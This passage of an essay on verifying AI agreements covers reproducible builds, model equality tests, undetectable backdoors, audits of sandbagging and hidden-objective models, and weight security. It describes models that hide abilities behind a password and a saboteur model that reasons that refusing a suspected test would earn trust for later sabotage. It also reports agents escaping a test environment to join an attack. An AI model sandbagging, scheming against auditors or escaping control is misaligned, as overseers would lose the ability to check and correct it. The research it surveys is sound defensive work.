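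Companies could check what code runs by sharing a building. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes a data centre with a "Glass Perimeter", in which the operator and the other party each have their own computers. A splitter on the incoming cable sends every request to both sets of computers for processing, and a second splitter lets both parties see what leaves the building. If both have agreed to run the same software, the other party can presumably detect a substitution by comparing the outgoing data with its own results. The design is at an early stage but seems to need engineering more than a scientific breakthrough. It would provide good evidence only about the traffic through that building.

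### Rebuilding the software

Reproducible builds, which software engineers use, are a more modest version of monitored reconstruction. Programmers usually distribute an executable file, or binary, and reading the source code is no help if the binary came from different source. With a reproducible build, anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. An inspector can therefore compile the source it has reviewed and check whether the hash of the result matches the hash of the file in use.

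Ordinary software often fails this test for mundane reasons. A compiler may write the date into the compiled file, or process source files in whatever order the disk returns them. Two untampered builds of the same code then differ, and an inspector can't easily distinguish a harmless difference from a hidden change. Developers have to remove these sources of variation one at a time.

Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a compromised compiler. Unix co-creator Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes how an attacker could alter a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. The password program's source code would be unchanged, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the alteration. To hide it, the attacker adds a second alteration that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates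 its own source code. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both alterations from the source. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built with the altered one inherits the alterations. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they didn't write themselves.

Reproducible builds don't catch this. If everyone uses the altered compiler, everyone gets the same altered binary, and all the hashes agree.

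David A. Wheeler developed a defence that uses a second compiler of unrelated origin. The inspector translates the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, it should produce exactly the same file when given its own source code, because both translators follow that code. If it contains Thompson's trick, the files differ. The check misses the trick only if the second compiler contains a matching one, which is unlikely if the two compilers have nothing in common. The check also requires the compiler to produce identical output each time it translates the same code, and a thorough inspector would have to ask similar questions about the operating system and the chips.

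Model weights are harder to verify than binaries. In principle, a partner could repeat the training run and check whether it produces the same weights. But that would cost about as much as the original run, and the weights would probably not match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order can vary when thousands of chips work together. These small differences grow over a long run. For most purposes, a partner would have to accept the weights the developer presents and check only that they are the ones in use.

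### Huawei's source code in Britain

Britain spent about a decade trying to match reviewed source code to working products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors checked every year that it worked independently of Huawei's headquarters. The head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board that oversaw its work.

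The plan always included showing that the code under review was the code running in the networks. The centre would compile Huawei's source itself and compare the result with the version Huawei had built in China. It looked for "binary equivalence", a looser standard than a bit-for-bit match because it allows differences that someone can explain.

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). In December 2016, Huawei promised the full code and the tools for building it, and it appears to have supplied the full code since 2017.

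The centre had Huawei's source code, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) said nobody could yet be confident that the code under review was precisely the code running on the equipment in use. By 2018 the centre had a repeatable build of only one of the four products Huawei offered for testing, a piece of broadband equipment. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked.

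The centre's engineers traced the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. The build machines held leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were out of date and gave different results between runs or depending on the machine's settings. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre couldn't easily recreate many of the build environments. It had described many of these faults in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. The centre and the NCSC eventually agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole process than to keep trying to match products one by one.

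The work progressed in 2019, when the centre verified eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board accepted this as evidence that the centre had inspected those particular products, but Huawei had achieved the result through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei promised equivalence for official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded that eight product builds met the standard during 2020, as expected, and repeated Huawei's promise.

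The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. That is discouraging for an agreement between AI developers, because carelessness and deception can produce the same mismatch. Treating every mismatch as cheating will often punish an honest developer, but accepting "our build process is messy" as an explanation lets a dishonest developer use the same excuse.

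Reviewing different versions of the same product also added to the centre's work. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network, for only four operators. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so the centre couldn't rely on reviews done in other countries. AI developers change their software constantly, so an inspector the size of the centre, which had about forty staff, would struggle to keep up.

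The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out that a successful match also doesn't show that the code is good. The review was useful even without a match, because British operators could act on the problems it found. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to them.

British operators had Huawei's equipment in their own networks, so Britain could compare the installed binary with the source code. AI developers would usually lack this advantage when checking a rival's code, because the rival keeps its models on computers it controls and sends customers only the answers.

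### Testing a model through its answers

A partner that has a trusted copy of the weights can test the online model statistically. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so one differing answer does not prove that the models differ. The tester therefore sends the same prompts many times to both the online model and the trusted copy, and checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

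Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. They score how similar two answers are by counting the positions where their characters match. If the models are the same, an answer from the service should on average resemble the trusted copy's answers as much as other answers from the service. If the models differ, answers from the same source will tend to be more alike than answers from different sources. To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the labels "service" and "copy" many times and count how often the shuffled data show a gap as large.

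Such a test can raise a false alarm, at a rate the tester chooses in advance (commonly 5%), or miss a real difference. With about ten answers per prompt, the test by Gao and colleagues had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. They then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had released.

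The 11 services weren't necessarily cheating. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save money, which is called quantisation, and this changes the answers slightly. Partners would have to agree beforehand which changes count as a breach.

The error rates matter more when the partners test repeatedly. At a 5% false alarm rate, a partner testing weekly would wrongly accuse an honest developer two or three times a year. The partner could wait for a second failed test before complaining. If the tests are independent, this lowers the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but an alteration that one test detects 77.4% of the time would then be caught only about 60% of the time. Collecting more answers in each test improves detection without adding false alarms, so partners can solve much of this problem by spending more on testing.

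A developer that is trying to fool the test is harder to catch. It could send only a tenth of its requests to the undeclared model, which would shrink the difference between the two distributions of answers to a tenth. The test's measure depends on the square of that difference, so the measure would fall to a hundredth, and the tester would need roughly a hundred times as many answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined random substitution of this kind, along with quantisation and services that behave well only on recognised benchmark questions. They found that tests based on text alone were weak against subtle or adaptive cheating. Tests that use the probabilities the model assigns to each word were stronger, but many services don't reveal those probabilities.

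A cooperative developer can make the test much more sensitive by agreeing on the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. An honest service should then give the same answer as the trusted copy, apart from small rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) uses this idea to distinguish a model quantised to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cheating becomes much harder to hide because nearly every word is evidence. This method also suits an agreement better than secret testing does, since the developer has promised to cooperate and a refusal to share the random numbers would be informative.

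All these tests need a trusted copy of the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a developer that keeps its weights secret would have to give a copy to its rival or to someone both trust. It could publish a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, but a partner could not run the tests on that value alone. The tests also cover only the model that answers the tester's requests. They cannot detect a model that the developer uses only internally, which may be the model that matters most for an agreement about the pace of AI research.

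## What do genuine code and weights reveal about how a system will behave?

Once a partner has confirmed that a developer has shared its real training code and the weights it uses to serve customers, how much the partner can learn from them depends on the terms of the agreement. If the agreement limits a model's size, the partner can open the file and count the parameters. If it forbids models that would help someone make a biological weapon, or models that secretly favour their maker, the partner has to work out from the files how the model will act in situations nobody has tested.

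### What the training code leaves out

The program that first trains a language model repeatedly has it predict the next word of a text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This process is much the same whether the resulting model is helpful or malicious, because much of the difference comes from the data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one open-weight model 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Within each training method, they kept the settings fixed and changed only the examples. An inspector who read the code without the examples could not have told apart copies trained by the same method.

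*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) similarly argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. The paper discusses software that governments use to pick tax returns for audit or travellers for extra checks. It was a reply to twenty years of calls from legal scholars for more transparency, which publishing the source code seemed the obvious way to provide.

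Genuine source code often reveals too little about how a system will behave, because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the security software OpenSSL in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on the code and anyone could read it, but nobody identified the flaw until 2014. Kroll and colleagues argue that machine learning makes prediction even harder, because the code shows only the method of learning and not the rule that the system learned from its data.

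Disclosure is often unnecessary because an agency can commit to a rule in advance, keep it secret, and later use cryptography to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. It suits tax audits, where publishing the rule would help cheats avoid an audit.

The first half of the argument applies even more strongly to neural networks, because a developer that shares only its training code has not shared the rule that determines the network's behavior. An ordinary program's source code at least contains that rule, even if it is hard to follow.

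The second half carries over only partly. A developer could prove that the same weights answered every customer, a kind of procedural regularity. But Kroll and colleagues say that following a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule. To prove more than consistency, they recommend building the system from the start around invariants, facts that stay true whatever input the program receives. An engineer can do this for a program that refuses to start a training run above a set size, but nobody knows how to do it for a language model that must never help with a weapon. Even defining exactly what counts as help would be hard.

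Joshua Kroll has since argued, in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), that algorithms are fundamentally understandable and that such systems shouldn't be treated as mysterious. The earlier article pointed out that choosing a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. Developers could therefore agree not to build models they can't explain, but at present such a rule would probably ban all the leading models.

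### Why nobody can read the weights

The weights contain the learned rule, but not in a form that people can easily read. A programmer who wants an account to open only for the right password writes a line of code to check it, and a reviewer can find that line. In a neural network, a single weight usually has no meaning of its own. It helps produce many unrelated answers, and each idea is spread over many weights. An inspector could follow every multiplication behind a refusal and still not know what would have changed the model's answer.

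Inspectors can't try every input either, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Researchers have instead built tools that break some of a model's internal activity into parts people can label. One of these, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that separates the activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. Such tools give an inspector clues about what the model is processing, but not a readable copy of the program.

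### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a developer can hide a behaviour in some models without leaving a trace in the weights that anyone could feasibly find. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly (perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount). On ordinary applications, the model is as accurate as one without a backdoor.

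They proved two results. One covers any classifier, but only when the inspector has black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. Such an inspector cannot feasibly find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and much of internet security relies on the same assumption.

The other result covers an inspector with white-box access, who sees the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. No efficient method (one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows) can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof applies only to two simple designs, random Fourier feature models and networks with one hidden layer of random units. For the Fourier models, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions)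 are hard to solve. For the networks, it assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find. Both assumptions are plausible but unproven.

A backdoor in models like these is a hidden change of the kind Duclaux and colleagues analysed, so inspecting the models cannot confirm that a developer has kept a promise not to plant one.

The leading language models are very different from these networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the white-box proof requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, and a pre-trained model's weights do not. Other researchers have extended the result to language models by using a technique for scrambling programs, but the technique is far too slow to use in practice. Even the honest models in that work have to contain scrambled circuits, which would look suspicious in a real model.

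Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, have since shown how to hide a backdoor in networks with many layers. Their result is stronger in one respect, because even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly do better than guess whether the backdoor is there. The backdoor also works differently, letting its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. But the network's first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that in one of the 2022 designs, someone without the key could manipulate the model more effectively than the person who had it, a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them.

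In both white-box results, a cheating developer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A partner could therefore help choose those numbers and ask for proof that the developer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this, but warn that the proof would take considerably more work than the training. They also think the approach suits a company that supplies only computing power, and would be much harder to apply to one that also supplies expertise. AI developers design their own training methods, so it would be harder to apply to them.

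*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, but this depends on the correct answers having a helpful mathematical structure. It is hard to see what that structure would be for open-ended conversation.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose only power is to control the labels in a model's training data. It proves that if such an attacker can teach a model to recognise a secret trigger, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it too, by repeating the attacker's training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. The result is more useful to a developer that fears sabotage by outsiders than to a partner that suspects the developer, because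 the partner would not have the examples and a dishonest developer could write a backdoor directly into the weights. The proof is also about identifying the trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Auditors with and without the weights

These proofs are of little help in judging whether inspectors can find less perfectly hidden behaviour in a real language model. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by training a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train models, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams of people investigated the model and three found the hidden objective, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a later copy of the model for others to practise on. This shows that a capable team can sometimes succeed, but auditors vary in skill, and four teams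 are too few to measure how much any one kind of access helps.

A later game was much harder for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning that they hide their abilities during tests. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

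The auditing team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two correctly, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

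But access did help in some ways. The probes were significantly better than black-box methods at spotting deception, although the odd habits also set off false alarms. Retraining helped most. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

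This last problem matters less for an agreement that limits dangerous abilities than it did in the game, because the partner mainly needs to know what the model can do, whether or not the model was hiding that ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbagging may be harder to undo than the password version, and their tests had clear right answers. The inspector also needs a correct example of the dangerous task, which may be hard to obtain or unwise to write down.

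AuditBench is the broadest comparison of white-box with black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each target. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. This doesn't require the weights, but many commercial services don't let customers use a model this way.

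Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Some tools produced misleading output, and the auditor wasted effort on it. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they didn't have. Access to the weights can't itself have caused the lower success rate, because an inspector with the weights can do everything that one without them can.

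However, white-box tools were sometimes very useful. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when someone mentioned specific legislation. In one version, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder picked up features related to AI governance, which gave the auditor ideas for what to ask about. With each of two black-box tools, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

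*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a similar pattern for poisoned training data. For each of 108 models, the auditor had to identify which of 141 tasks someone had tampered with. A method that used only the probabilities the models gave to each word had the right task among its top three guesses for 66 models. Comparing the models' internal activity with that of the original, untampered model achieved this for 29 models at best. Internal comparisons succeeded every time only when the auditor also had clean models that had been through similar extra training, which a partner would rarely have.

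These results do not show that weights are useless to an inspector. The tools are new, and a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might use them better. But the researchers added each hidden behaviour through brief extra training, which Sheshadri and colleagues suspect makes it easier to find than one that develops gradually. For now, an inspector may learn more from prompting and retraining a model in unusual ways than from looking at its internal activity.

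### When a model recognises the test

Evidence from tests is reliable only if the model behaves the same way outside them. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which leading models could detect evaluations and behaved differently as a result. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, good results may show only that it can detect tests.

For example, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, helped by an AI that generated about 2,100 test conversations, identified all five correctly within two hours. In one conversation, a saboteur received an improper order to release a model. It wrote that the order might be a test and that refusing might earn it trust it could use for sabotage later,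 and then it refused. The auditor caught this model because it wrote such reasoning down. Treutlein and colleagues say that models better at noticing tests might have hidden their intentions, and leave that case to future work.

Tests can provide much less evidence if a model recognises them. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it doesn't recognise as tests. If it never recognises a test, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and never misbehaves in those, the chance falls to 26%. If it recognises every test, running more won't help. The inspector needs more realistic tests or some way to stop the model from recognising them.

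An inspector with the weights can try to do the latter by altering the model's internal activity while it runs. This might become the best reason to want white-box access, but the honesty tool in AuditBench, which worked in a similar way, lowered the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

The developer's own software can also recognise tests, as in the services that Cai, Shi and colleagues examined. *KBF* (2026) warns that a service could forward a fixed set of test questions to the genuine model, so inspectors would have to keep changing the questions, even just to identify the model.

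### Which terms the weights can support

Weights are good evidence of compliance with terms that can be checked without interpreting the numbers. A partner can count the weights to check that a model is within a size limit. Their arrangement shows the model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers. A hash can establish that the model in use is the one that passed a test, or that nobody has trained it further during a pause.

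A limit on training computation is harder to check. Training the most common type of language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training data. A model with 100 billion weights therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 2 trillion tokens, and ten times as many for 20 trillion, but both runs produce files of the same size. The partner might guess from the model's performance which run took place, but it would need the training records to be confident.

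When an agreement restricts dangerous abilities, an inspector can prove that a developer has broken it by getting the model to perform a forbidden task, but cannot prove that the developer has complied. If the inspector fails, the model may be unable to do the task, or the inspector may not have found the right prompt or training example. Failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the inspector was allowed to retrain it, but it is still not conclusive.

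Inspecting code and weights can't yet confirm that a model has safe goals or no hidden behaviour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if countries can securely test the right model, because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage.

AuditBench gives a rough idea of how little a clean audit proves. Suppose a partner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. The best tool caught hidden behaviours 58% of the time. If it never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the partner's estimate to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was only 22.2%, which would lower the estimate only to about 8%. A developer trying to deceive its partner would presumably make its model at least that hard to audit.

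## What does a developer risk by handing over its code and weights?

A developer that shares its code and weights risks a dishonest recipient misusing them or an honest recipient failing to keep them secure. The access most useful to an inspector is also the most useful to a thief. For example, retraining a model can reveal hidden abilities, but anyone who can retrain a model can also train it to do harm.

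### A copy that nobody can recall

A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. A developer can slow the theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, it would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to spot it. Handing the files to a partner gives up that protection unless the partner sets the same limit.

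A developer cannot revoke its weights once they leak. While customers use a model over the internet, the developer can filter their requests, close the accounts of people who abuse it, or withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of this to a copy running on someone else's chips. The copy keeps the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove that training cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, using a single graphics processor.

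A stolen model does less commercial damage as it falls behind newer ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight Chinese models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that gap is typical, a stolen copy of a leading model would stay ahead of what anyone can download for about half a year. The risk of misuse lasts longer, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

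### What different thieves would take

A criminal group with no researchers would want the weights, since it could use them immediately if it had enough chips to run them. A rival developer might prefer the training code, because a method that halves the computation needed for a given result is worth about as much to it as doubling its chips, and the method may work on the next model too. A thief with both the code and the weights could continue the developer's work from roughly the point it had reached.

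Outputs are the easiest to get, because the developer sells them. In distillation, the copier sends a model many prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The copier needs a model of its own to start from, and it copies only the abilities its prompts bring out. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

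The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American competitors' models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call this the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the true cost of the data.

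These accusations come from one side in a national rivalry, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability came from copied answers. But if the accusations are even roughly right, a developer that shares no files is already losing some of its advantage through its ordinary business. Giving a partner black-box access would then add fairly little to that loss, especially with a cap on the number of requests. A thousand test prompts, each answered ten times in 500 tokens, produce 5 million tokens, while the agencies describe billions.

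Defences against distillation can interfere with verification. The agencies suggest that providers vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning, or quietly send suspected copiers to a less capable model. A partner that compared the service with a trusted copy of the weights would then find a mismatch, even though the developer had substituted the model only to protect itself. The agencies also list round-the-clock use without normal human variation as a warning sign, and automated compliance tests would look much the same. Partners would therefore have to register their testing accounts in advance, but a dishonest developer could then give only those accounts the approved model.

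### More recipients, more ways in

Each recipient of the weights gives attackers another target. Suppose each company that holds a copy has a 5% chance of having it stolen in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft within three years is then about 14% with one holder and about 46% with four. The 5% is invented, and an attacker would probably look for the weakest holder instead of picking one at random. If six companies all exchanged weights, each would hold all six companies' models, and one break-in could expose them all.

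The research organisation RAND supplied a scale for this kind of risk in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They described 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for an easy target
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
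4. the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking agencies
5. those agencies' top-priority operations

Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

A year later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it adopted a security standard aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop a state that had singled the company out. That seems close to RAND's third level. If Anthropic shared its code and weights with a partner at the second level, it would lose much of this protection, because a thief could steal them from the partner instead.

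Even large customers may not know how well a developer protects its weights. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bill that two American senators introduced in September 2026. It would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report any known or suspected incidents and how they prevent theft of their weights. If the Pentagon needs a law to learn this, a developer will probably find it hard to judge whether a rival can keep shared code and weights safe.

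RAND's scale also predates AI systems that can do much of the hacking themselves. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them joined the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. If small groups can run that many capable agents, they may be able to attempt operations that only a state could have staffed in 2024. Developers would then need stronger security to stay at the same level on the scale.

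### Why sharing code can tighten a race

Sharing can hurt a developer even if nobody steals or misuses anything, because it changes the race between developers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the effects of openness depend on what is shared. He considered openness about safety methods clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and how it governs itself. He was much more worried about sharing source code and scientific ideas.

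Bostrom's main concern is that shared code brings competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Bostrom imagines a system that works fully but needs another six months to be made safe. A team with a small lead that took the six months might lose it to a less careful team. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. As the number of teams near the front grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

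Bostrom used "openness" mostly to mean publishing code for everyone, and a private exchange between two leaders would work somewhat differently. It would narrow the gap between them but could widen their joint lead over everyone else. Bostrom notes that a large coalition with a big lead could be careful without falling behind. The exchange would also favour the partner with more chips to run the code on. If both partners built on the same code, both systems could inherit the same flaw.

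Bostrom allowed that publishing code early might do little harm, since the ideas would spread before the dangerous stage anyway. That exception is harder to rely on now. Amodei argues for slowing down partly on the grounds that AI systems are already helping to build their successors and shortening the time between generations.

### Knowing who is ahead

Bostrom was less sure about openness about capabilities. It would help governments and the public prepare, but it makes the race more dangerous in some models, including one he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

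In the model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins without one, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

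Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to that team and accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so overtaking is better whenever *s* is above *d*/*e*. The leader therefore has to keep its safety down to *d*/*e* to stay in front, and this limit falls as its lead shrinks.

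When *e* is 1, each team minds losing as much as a disaster. If each team's capability is also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average lead is one third. Average safety is then also one third, so the chance of a disaster is two thirds.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both do better. When they choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that then adds a small amount *x* to its safety gains about *x*/2 from safer victories, but loses about *x* times its safety level because its chance of winning falls by about *x*. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of one half, so disaster follows only half the time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found more generally that danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

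The model also quantifies Bostrom's worry about code. When developers can see each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, sharing that halves the lead also halves the winner's safety.

But the teams in this model cannot make agreements, and neither can make its own safety depend on the other's. The result gives developers a reason to hide how close the race is, but not whether they are keeping a promise. The same training records would reveal both, which is a problem for a pacing agreement.

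### Who gains from opening a model

Some companies publish their models voluntarily, even though this can help rivals. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) offers an explanation, assuming that a developer cares about its progress relative to its best competitor. Publishing a model brings the developer benefits from outsiders, such as bug fixes and easier recruitment, but also helps its rivals. Under this assumption, the developer publishes if its own gain is larger than the improvement in its best competitor's position.

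Suppose developers A, B and C have made 10, 8 and 5 units of progress, and that a developer gains 1 unit by opening its model. If C opens its model, A might learn little from a weaker model and gain 0.5, while B might gain 1. C then has 6 units to A's 10.5, so the gap between them narrows from 5 to 4.5. If A opens its model, B might gain 2. A then has 11 units to B's 10, so A's lead shrinks from 2 to 1. Trailing developers therefore have the most reason to open their models, and leaders the least. A developer can also open a model partly, for example by releasing the weights but not the training code.

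A private exchange looks even less attractive in this model because it brings no help from outsiders. With only two developers, any relative gain for one is a loss for the other, so no swap could benefit both. Two trailing developers could both gain on a leader by swapping code, but that would speed up the race. However, Mladenovic and colleagues include only progress in the payoffs, not danger. A leader would have to value a slower or safer race for its own sake before an exchange made sense.

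### The case for sharing anyway

Bostrom also gives some of the best reasons to share, including that secrecy makes several teams do the same work. Removing that duplication in capabilities research speeds up the race, but removing it in safety research frees people to study problems that nobody has covered. If six companies each build the same test for a dangerous ability, five of them could have built something else.

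Outsiders also notice different faults than the developer does. Bostrom thinks developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get much better feedback on what a system can do. Outside help should therefore improve safety more than performance. Outsiders may have less of a stake in the product, too. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed in open code for years, but most people who read that code were not looking for flaws, as paid inspectors would be.

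Access to weights can also matter in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack. Hugging Face's staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute.

Sharing can also remove a developer's fear that a rival has a hidden lead. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it may skip precautions for no reason. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a few. The United States kept building missiles anyway. Better information therefore doesn't automatically end a race, but a government that knows it is ahead can at least consider stopping.

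Bostrom adds that developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less motive to put speed before safety. But this requires openness that is hard to reverse, because a developer's earlier openness is not a credible commitment if it can stop sharing once its work becomes valuable.

Most of these benefits don't require a swap of code or weights, and developers already share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The case for sharing safety work is much stronger than for sharing everything, although developers can't perfectly separate safety work from other work. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product.

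### Transparency against security

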